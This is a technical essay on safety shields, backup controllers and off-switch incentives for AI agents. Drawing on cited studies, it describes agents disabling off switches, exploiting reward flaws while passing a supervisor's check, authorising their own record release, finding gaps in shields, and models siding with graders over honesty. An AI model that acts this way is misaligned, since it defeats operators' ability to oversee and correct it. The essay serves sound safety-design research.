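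Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider whether the predictor itself might become dangerous, for example by systematically understating risks to bring about some outcome. Their design never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*,

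where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious deception would take many coordinated errors that training does nothing to encourage. But they have not measured either quantity in a working system.

This result addresses whether a predictor is honest, not whether it has enough data to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data, and they define safety relative to what the data support, which may differ from the truth. An honest predictor can therefore still underestimate the probability of a kind of disaster that it has never seen.

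### When the agent leaves familiar territory

All these estimates become less reliable when conditions change. Three million trades in a calm market are weak evidence about a crisis, yet under both the interval methods and the extreme-value fit they would count as strong evidence of safety. The Bayesian bound accounts for a change only if one of the theories describes it. The agent can also change conditions itself. If its records come from $1,000 trades and it then makes a $1 million trade, its order may move the price.

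An agent that maximises expected value tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated, because among thousands of possible actions, some will look better than they are by chance. If the shield uses the raw frequency of harm as its single estimate of risk, it assigns zero risk both to an action that caused no harm in 20 trials and to one that caused none in 2 million. Interval shields and the cautious Bayesian guardrail avoid this error because they treat a lack of data as a reason to block.

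That protection works only if the shield can detect that a situation is new. Suppose its model records a bond's credit rating but not its issuer. If the agent finds a fraudulent bond with a good rating and an unusually high return, the shield will treat the history of honest bonds with that rating as evidence that this one is safe, and the range will be narrow and wrong.

A low estimate can also mislead the agent that receives it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A risk predictor scored the agent's planned action 0.0 and prompted it to come up with a safer action of its own. The agent took the score as proof that all the conditions for the appeal had been met and went ahead with its original plan.

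## What happens after an action is blocked

When a shield blocks an agent's action, what happens instead can be worse than the action itself. Even a perfect estimate of risk therefore prevents harm only if the shield responds safely.

Suppose an agent is moving $200,000 between two of a client's accounts, and the shield blocks the deposit after the agent has made the withdrawal. If nothing further happens, the money is in neither account, and the client may miss a payment. The shield could have avoided this by checking both steps before allowing the first. Blocked actions are harder to handle on an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air while someone works out what to do.

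| Response to an unsafe action | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The agent wants to send an email | A transfer is half finished or an aircraft is in flight |
| Substitute the nearest allowed action | A robot arm is moving slightly too fast | A small change alters the meaning of the action |
| Hand over to a backup controller | A car has room to brake | Recovery is no longer possible |
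| Pause for a person | A payment can wait until tomorrow | The danger grows before anyone replies |

When a shield replaces a blocked action, Könighofer and colleagues suggest using a similar action or the agent's second choice. Similarity makes sense for speeds and steering angles, but the request most similar to a blocked payment might be a payment to a stranger whose account number differs by one digit. If the agent maximises expected value, its second choice may be another high-stakes, low-probability plan.

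### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state to which the action would lead.
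3. If the trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, a switch puts the backup controller in charge.

The third step must avoid both unsafe states and states that inevitably lead to them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time. To exclude such states, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. A strict shield's safe states are similar, but they depend on the best possible response instead of what one particular controller can do.

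A car with speed *v* and maximum braking *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. Suppose the car is 50 metres from a wall and the monitor checks it every half second. If the car keeps its speed until the next check, it will have exactly 40 metres left, so the monitor allows this. If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it will have 39.4 metres left but need 50.6, so the switch applies the brakes. In practice, designers add a margin for how far the state can change between checks.

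The switch may have to act long before anything looks wrong. Suppose the client's $1 million is in shares that take three days to sell and could lose up to 20% a day. If the backup controller starts selling today, the client keeps at least $512,000, but waiting until tomorrow could leave only $409,600. To guarantee at least $500,000, the switch must therefore act while the balance is still $1 million. In the all-or-nothing venture, the shield has to stop the payment itself, because no backup controller can get the money back once the agent has paid.

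The designer must also decide when to return control to the agent. If the agent regains control as soon as the system is out of danger, it may propose the same action again, and control can switch rapidly between the agent and the backup controller. A latched switch keeps the backup controller in charge until another condition is met, such as a reset by a person. This seems better for an agent that is still pursuing a low-probability plan.

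Backup controllers can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft with one system that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. If the aircraft avoids the ground first, it may enter the forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build.

### Checking that a safe return exists

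Calculating every recoverable state in advance is often too hard. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of these states as the main constraint on designing a safe switch. Model-predictive shielding instead checks one state at a time by simulation. Let *x*′ be the predicted state after the proposed action, and let φ(*i*, *x*′) be the state after the backup controller has then run for *i* steps. The shield allows the action only if

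φ(*i*, *x*′) breaks no rule for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1, and φ(*N*, *x*′) lies in *B*,

where *B* is a small set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, *B* might contain the states in which it is parked. An aeroplane could circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft could stay in a safe orbit.

Because of the condition on the last state, a short simulation can guarantee lasting safety. After every allowed action, the backup controller has a safe route to *B*, which it can follow if the agent's next proposal fails the check. The Atari shield that looked five steps ahead had no such condition, so it could allow a move that led to unavoidable harm on the sixth step.

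The backup controller doesn't have to be reliable. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks at run time can replace proving in advance that the controller is safe. If the controller fails to find a new safe route, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

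The shield's simulation has to be accurate, but errors can grow as the simulated route gets longer. A single route also leaves out rare events. To protect against tail harm, the shield must simulate the whole range of states the system might reach, which makes it more cautious.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A Simplex switch is abrupt because the car either follows the agent's command or brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. This function, *h*(*x*), measures the safety margin in state *x* and is zero at the edge of the safe region. For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/2*b*, where *d* is the current distance.

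Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is the change that happens without any action and *g* is the effect of the action *u*. The shield requires

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*k* · *h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and *k* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. After time *t*, it is at least its starting value times e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, so it never becomes negative. Hobbs and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of *h* in place of *k* · *h*.

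Many actions may satisfy the inequality, so the shield solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>agent</sub>‖², subject to the inequality and the physical limits on *u*.

The shield leaves a safe action alone and otherwise makes the smallest change that makes the action safe. For the car, *u* is the acceleration, and the inequality becomes *u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1). At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, the margin is 10 metres. With *k* = 1, the limit is −2.5, so if the agent tries to accelerate, the shield brakes at half strength. With *k* = 2, the limit is 0, and the car may keep its speed. A larger *k* makes the shield intervene later and more sharply.

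The car always has an allowed action because full braking keeps the margin constant. For more complicated systems, the hard part is finding a function *h* that ensures there is always an allowed action.

A shield that makes the smallest possible correction keeps as much of a bad plan as the rule permits. If the agent tries to put a client's entire $1 million account into an all-or-nothing venture, and the balance must not fall below $500,000, the nearest allowed action is to invest $500,000. The client still loses half the account in 999 cases out of 1,000. Refusing the investment altogether would change the agent's action more but would be far better for the client.

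Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-function shield on a modified F-16 in September 2024. To save computing time, it blended the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, instead of solving an optimisation problem:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e<sup>−β*h*</sup>.

Here β is a positive constant, so the backup command gains weight as the margin shrinks and takes over completely when the margin reaches zero. In 14 test scenarios, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load on the aircraft and pilot, as a multiple of gravity). The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the shield's model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. It also bobbed up and down when the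 pilot pushed against the altitude floor. These are good results, but a pilot flying planned tests is less likely to find errors in the model than an agent that can learn from thousands of attempts.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014, is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft's wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

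In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. As the third call went out, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced in May 2020 that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to Defence Blog. More than 600 US Air Force F-16s carried the system then. The count is old and doesn't include failures or unnecessary activations. The system was still in use in March 2026, when the US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician servicing its components.

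Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would not have accepted a system that kept interrupting them. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off.

Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a nuisance activation. In a 1995 study meant to define the term precisely, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Under the resulting rule, the system acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation signal, for example, might cause it to roll the aircraft upside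 down and pull it into the ground.

Two design choices in aircraft ground-collision avoidance systems don't carry over well to AI agents. Pilots can interrupt the system or turn it off, which is sensible because they also want to avoid the ground. An agent pursuing a long shot has a reason to disable its shield, so only the operator should be able to interrupt it or turn it off. The aircraft system can also wait until the last moment to act, because pulling up is reliable and engineers understand the physics well. An agent that waits until the last moment to sell in a market crash may find no buyers.

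### Waiting for a person

Asking a person is sensible when the decision depends on the operator's attitude to risk and delay would do little harm, but it is dangerous if waiting uses up the time left for recovery. If the agent with the falling shares waits until tomorrow for permission to sell, the shield can no longer guarantee the $500,000 minimum. In the 2016 incident, even an instructor watching closely could not have saved the student by radio.

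The shield can reduce the danger of waiting for approval by first moving the system into a state where it can wait safely. An aircraft, for example, can circle at a safe height. If that isn't possible, the request needs a deadline. If no answer comes by then, the backup controller should act while it still can.

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a shield for agents that plan simulated medical evacuations. The shield distinguishes definite violations from suspected ones, and can either refuse suspected violations or refer them to an operator. When it refused both kinds, it stopped all nine scripted attacks. When it referred suspected violations instead, the researchers counted one attack as successful, but they didn't test whether a real operator would have stopped it.

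The approval must also come from someone other than the agent. In an early version, the agent used one of its tools to authorise the release of a medical record, then released it. The researchers then changed the shield to ignore any approval from the agent.

### Recovering when a limit is already broken

Sometimes the system is already unsafe when the shield has to act. Suppose the client's account has fallen to $450,000 and still consists of falling shares. A shield that blocks every action that leaves the balance below $500,000 would also stop the agent from selling those shares.

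*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. A language model proposed adjustments, and a shield tried each one on a copy of the grid before accepting or rejecting it. After a rejection, the model could propose something else. The grid could recover in every scenario, but only through several adjustments. The table shows how many episodes ended in full recovery.

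| Rule for accepting an adjustment | Three selected scenarios (21 episodes) | All 24 scenarios (120 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| No overload may remain | 0 | 0 |
| Total overload may rise by at most 5% | 9 | 96 |
| No new line may become overloaded | 20 | 113 |
| No new overloads, and no existing one may grow by more than about 5% | 21 | 120 |

The strictest rule rejected every first step because no single adjustment could end the overload, so the grid stayed overloaded in every episode. Without a shield, the model recovered in only one of the 21 episodes.

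A limit on the total overload can allow an adjustment that makes one line much worse. For example, if an adjustment changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. Such a step can also leave the agent stuck, because it reduces the total but leads away from a full recovery.

Zhou and colleagues prove that replacing the total with another single score can't solve the problem. Suppose only line A is overloaded in one state, by 2, while lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9 in another. Any single score rates at least one of these states as no worse than the other, so a shield using it would allow a move to that state. Moving from the first state to the second overloads line B, and moving from the second to the first more than doubles the overload on A. The shield therefore has to check each line separately.

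The most successful rule can still let an overload grow by 5% at each step, which makes it 48% larger after eight steps. The guarantee also requires the simulator to match the real grid, and the agent still has to propose useful actions. In a second test, with batteries in buildings, one model recovered in only 10 of 15 episodes. The shield hadn't rejected any of its proposals in the scenario where it got stuck.

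### What refusals cost in a delivery task

Kekatos and colleagues measured the effects of refusals in 400 simulated evacuations. In each, the agent, a scripted planner, had to choose a facility for an urgent casualty and deliver the casualty's medical record there. It knew the travel times but not the rules on sharing records. Each refusal came with a reason. If the facility was not allowed to receive the record, the planner tried the next one. If an authorisation was missing, it requested one and tried again.

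| Result | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record was delivered | 100% | 85% |

The shield blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of these (80.5%), the planner then made a permitted delivery. It ended the other 60 without a delivery, where no permitted facility was within reach. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. The study's measure of overhead didn't include the extra travel time, which matters more to an urgent casualty than the added calls and planning.

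The high recovery rate depends partly on the planner, whose designers programmed it to respond correctly to each type of refusal. The researchers also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 12 episodes per condition. When they inserted a malicious instruction, the model broke the rules in six episodes without the shield and in none with it. When they didn't insert one, it broke the rules once without the shield and never with it, but the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode. For a less capable planner, refusals may therefore mostly disrupt ordinary work.

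An agent that keeps trying after a refusal may also find a gap in the shield. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a record in a forbidden location without triggering the location check. They discovered one of these gaps when an agent happened to take its steps in an order the shield didn't cover. They then extended the check to all five tools that can place a record.

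## How learning algorithms respond to being overridden

The planner in the evacuation tests responded to refusals as its designers had programmed it to. An agent that is still learning develops its own response, which depends on how its algorithm uses the experience of an override. With some algorithms, the agent learns to avoid overrides, either by obeying the rule or by getting around it, while with others it keeps proposing the same forbidden action forever.

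*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions can affect what an agent learns. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. The robot may learn from these interruptions that outdoor work earns little reward, and stay inside even on dry days.

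Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They showed that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, needs a small change to gain it. Their proofs assume that an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one, and that the agent can still explore enough to learn what every action does. The operator may therefore have to let the agent ignore some interruptions early in training.

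### Adding a supervisor to the model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this work to a much wider range of overrides. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

*P<sub>A</sub>*(*a* | π, *s*),

the probability that the system executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. With no supervisor, this is just π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent picks *a*. For a shield that permits only certain actions, it is zero for every forbidden action and π(*a* | *s*)/*Z* for every permitted one, where *Z* is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions.

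The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who first tests the agent in a simulation or examines the inside of its neural network. It can also represent a damaged motor that carries out the wrong command.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which an agent might try to keep overrides from reducing its reward. With an adversarial state incentive, it steers towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. With an adversarial policy incentive, it chooses actions that don't trigger an override. Despite its name, the second incentive includes ordinary obedience. An agent that buys the bond because the shield would block the all-or-nothing venture is avoiding an override in the way the operator wants.

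### Why Q-learning ignores the supervisor

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues. After each step, they move the estimate for the executed action towards a target. In Q-learning the target is

*R* + γ · max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum runs over every action in *s*′, including those the supervisor would block, and *P<sub>A</sub>* appears nowhere. Q-learning therefore arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

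Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

*R* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

In an ordinary MDP, the agent executes the action it picks. With a supervisor, the picked and executed actions can differ, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its update, *a*′, from the agent's own policy, and it ignores the supervisor, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed, so it learns which states lead to overrides. But it still picks its current action as if nobody would change it. It therefore has an incentive to seek out less supervised states, but not to adjust its current action to a possible override.

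Direct reward maximisation, by contrast, tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, so anything the supervisor does to the reward affects which policies it keeps, and the agent has both incentives.

Suppose an agent first chooses between two markets. In the supervised market, a long shot has an expected gain of $100,000, but the supervisor cancels it nearly every time, leaving the agent with no gain. A bond in the same market gains $10,000. The unsupervised market has high fees, so the long shot gains only $5,000 on average.

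| Algorithm | Estimated value of the supervised market | What the agent does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $100,000 | Proposes the long shot in the supervised market | About $0 |
| Virtual Sarsa | $100,000 | Proposes the long shot in the supervised market | About $0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | About $0 | Takes the long shot in the unsupervised market | $5,000 |
| Reward maximisation | $10,000 | Buys the bond in the supervised market | $10,000 |

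The reward maximiser is the only one that does what the operator wants, but only because avoiding supervision is expensive. If lower fees raised the long shot's gain in the unsupervised market to $60,000, it would move there too.

The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides assumes that the system executes every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks the venture violates this assumption. The agent never observes the venture's reward, so its estimate of the venture's value stays where it started. The agent keeps proposing the venture if that estimate was high and may never propose it if the estimate was low. If the agent uses a neural network instead of a table of values, the estimate also shifts as the agent learns about similar actions.

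### Three experiments

Langlois and Everitt compared these algorithms in three small environments. Their reward maximiser was an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy and favours the versions that score higher.

In one environment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one more point in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the episode and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of episodes, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

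Each algorithm trained 100 times for ten million steps, and all 100 runs produced the same policy. The averages in the table follow from the points and the 10% chance.

| Algorithm | Choice | Result | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw, unsupervised | 0.6 |
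| Evolution strategy | Reality | Passes the check and exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa began with roughly that behaviour, then learned behaviour that scored lower. This happened because agents in training sometimes act at random. About one time in 15, an agent passed the supervisor's check by accident and could then collect the 3 points, so its estimate of the value of exploiting the flaw in reality rose to 3.

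Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are nevertheless arguably the best of the four, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This helps during testing, but in use, an agent that is constantly overridden by its shield gets little done, and it will take the forbidden action as soon as the shield fails.

The other two environments are grids in which the agent has to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way there unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's own 90% of the time, and most of these random moves lead away from the goal.

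| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

In each grid, all runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy (10 runs according to the paper's appendix, 15 according to its charts), although virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training in the off-switch grid. No algorithm behaved well in both grids. The algorithms treat the supervisor's override and the whisky's effect alike, because both change an action between choice and execution, so an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself.

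### Choosing what the agent's record contains

The designer can avoid this trade-off by choosing which action the learning algorithm records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. If it records the action from before the override, the override becomes part of the environment's behavior, and Q-learning learns to account for it. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then avoid the whisky. This method works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere.

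For a robot with a shield, the natural choice is to record the command that the shield sends to the motors. Q-learning would then ignore the shield's corrections but still learn that a damaged motor doesn't carry out its commands.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe similar choices for a shield that replaces unsafe actions, though their shields allow no risk. For example, such a shield might replace the all-or-nothing venture with the bond, which gains $10,000.

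| How the algorithm treats the override | What it learns about the venture | Behaviour if the shield is later removed |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the $10,000 to the bond | Nothing | Depends on its initial estimate |
| Credits the $10,000 to the venture | It is worth as much as the bond | May choose either |
| Credits the bond and penalises the venture | It is worth less than the bond | Avoids the venture |

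Crediting the reward to the venture is harmless as long as the shield stays in place, since every proposal to take the venture results in a bond. But if the shield ever misses one, proposing ventures becomes the better strategy. Let *m* be the miss rate, *V* the venture's expected gain, *b* the bond's gain and *c* a penalty for each blocked proposal. A reward maximiser prefers to propose the venture if

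*m* · *V* + (1 − *m*) · (*b* − *c*) > *b*.

With *V* = $1,001,000, *b* = $10,000 and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the left side is $10,991 without a penalty, so the agent proposes the venture every time. A penalty of about $1,000 is enough to stop this, but the penalty has to grow with the prize, so no fixed penalty deters every long shot. If the shield refused the venture and the agent gained nothing, proposing it would be worth only $1,001, and the agent would buy the bond without any penalty. A plain refusal may therefore work better against long shots than a valuable substitute, if doing nothing is safe.

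### What penalties teach

In *Trial without Error* (2018), William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The system prevented all simple catastrophes, while agents that received penalties without any blocking eventually forgot what they had learned and caused catastrophes again. The system reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but couldn't eliminate them.

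An imperfect check can also become less reliable because the agent trains against it. Saunders and colleagues report that agents can learn misbehaviour that the check fails to detect, and *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports the same.

Hu and colleagues propose a way to use the check without penalties. When a monitor detects cheating, their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their tests, this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The tests covered only small models and simple monitors. A similar method might work for a shield, using its blocks instead of a monitor's warnings, but the shield would have to stay in use after training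 because the agent would have learned little about which actions to avoid.

### Shielding only in training or only in use

A shield that operates only during training protects the simulator, the robot or the client's money while the agent explores. The agent's behavior after the shield is removed depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning that assigns credit to the executed action may produce an agent that takes the forbidden action as soon as the shield is gone. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but not afterwards, so the car must not learn to rely on the supervisor. A penalty for being overridden helps because it teaches the car to stay on the road by itself.

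An agent that is shielded only during deployment has had no chance to learn how to evade the shield, but it also hasn't learned to work within the shield's rules. It may have learned to depend on actions that the shield now blocks, and each block can put it in a situation it never encountered in training. If the agent keeps learning during deployment, what its record contains matters again.

For an agent that might take long shots, the safest of these options is to shield it in both phases, assign credit to the executed action, and give no reward for a blocked proposal. The operator should also test the agent in a simulator without the shield, to see whether it has stopped proposing the gamble or had only been prevented from carrying it out.

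### Which case language-model training resembles

Langlois and Everitt prove their results for algorithms that store a value for every state and action in a table. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which sample responses, score them and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. These methods don't use a target with a maximum over next actions, so the reason Q-learning ignores a supervisor doesn't apply to them.

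Learning algorithms don't always behave like direct reward maximisers when they are overridden. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with a supervisor that favoured whichever action the policy considered least likely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

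For an agent that uses tools, the form of the override probably matters more. The model writes a request, the shield refuses it, and a denial message appears in the model's input. Training then adjusts the probability of the request the model wrote, and the refusal counts as a result of that request. This matches the case where the record contains the agent's original action, in which even Q-learning takes the supervisor into account. This suggests that a language model trained with an active shield will adapt to it. Language-model agents already change their proposals after a refusal, and training would strengthen whichever changes led to more reward.

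This inference fits a more general account of training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern's own selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express a related idea with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

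change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts take the shield into account and succeed 80% of the time, and the rest succeed 60% of the time. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance is 0.05 and the average fitness is 0.7. The share of attempts that take the shield into account therefore rises by 0.05/0.7, or about 7 percentage points, to 57%, although nobody rewarded that trait directly. The equation applies equally to attempts that obey the shield and attempts that evade it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

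Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If applied to training with a shield, such measurements could show whether being blocked teaches a model to obey the shield or evade it.

### Models that track their grader

The closest experimental evidence about language models concerns graders, the automated processes that score a model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper also counts a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, so the definition could cover a shield.

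A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its developers' preferences when those preferences agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one option and the developers preferred the other. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

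They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. The model could complete one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards task completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
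| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend varied between tasks. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

These results concern particular versions of one model, and mostly coding. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. So reward-seeking may depend on details of the training. *Physics of RL* suggests, using a toy model, that the variety of training tasks may matter, because a general habit of working out what earns reward is useful across many different tasks.

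None of these studies trained a model with a shield. If a reward-seeking model treated its shield as another grader, it might behave very well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it. The model behaves as its developers intended, but its restraint depends on what it believes about the grader. Similarly, an agent that avoids a low-probability plan only because it expects the shield to block it has a reason to pursue the plan wherever it believes the shield is absent. Good behaviour under the shield would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent behaves without it.

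### Goals that give the agent no reason to resist

Another approach is to change what the agent values, so that it has no reason to resist an override whatever the learning algorithm. An early example is *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *U* allows the action only if *U* is positive, so the expected values are

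E[*U*] for acting, 0 for switching off, and E[max(*U*, 0)] for waiting.

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the action is equally likely to gain $60 or lose $40, then on average acting is worth $10 and waiting is worth $30.

The result assumes that the robot cares only about the person's interests, is uncertain about them, and can rely on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 30 − 50*e* dollars, which is less than acting is worth once *e* exceeds 40%. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. The argument also fails for an agent with limited liability. Such an agent keeps the gains from a gamble but doesn't bear all the losses, so its interests differ from the person's.

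In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they are shut down at the same time. Such an agent prefers being shut down on Monday with $200 to being shut down on Monday with $100, but has no preference between being shut down on Monday with $100 and on Tuesday with $200. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. His proposal doesn't require the agent to share the operator's goals.

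For example, suppose an agent can pay $10 to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Balance if shut down on Monday | Balance if shut down on Tuesday | Chance of lasting until Tuesday | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pay | $100 | $200 | 10% | $110 |
| Pays | $90 | $190 | 90% | $180 |

An agent that maximises its expected balance pays $10 to interfere with the off switch. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes separately for each day and finds that paying costs it $10 either way, so it leaves the off switch alone.

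One objection is that an agent without a reason to resist shutdown also has no reason to preserve the off switch. If dismantling the switch yielded $1 worth of spare parts, the agent would dismantle it, because it would be $1 better off on either day. The operator would have to give the agent a separate reason to leave the switch intact.

The larger difficulty for a shield is that blocking an action usually leaves the agent running. The block changes how much money the agent has on Monday. Thornley's agent cares about that as much as any other agent does, so it would have the usual reasons to get around the shield.

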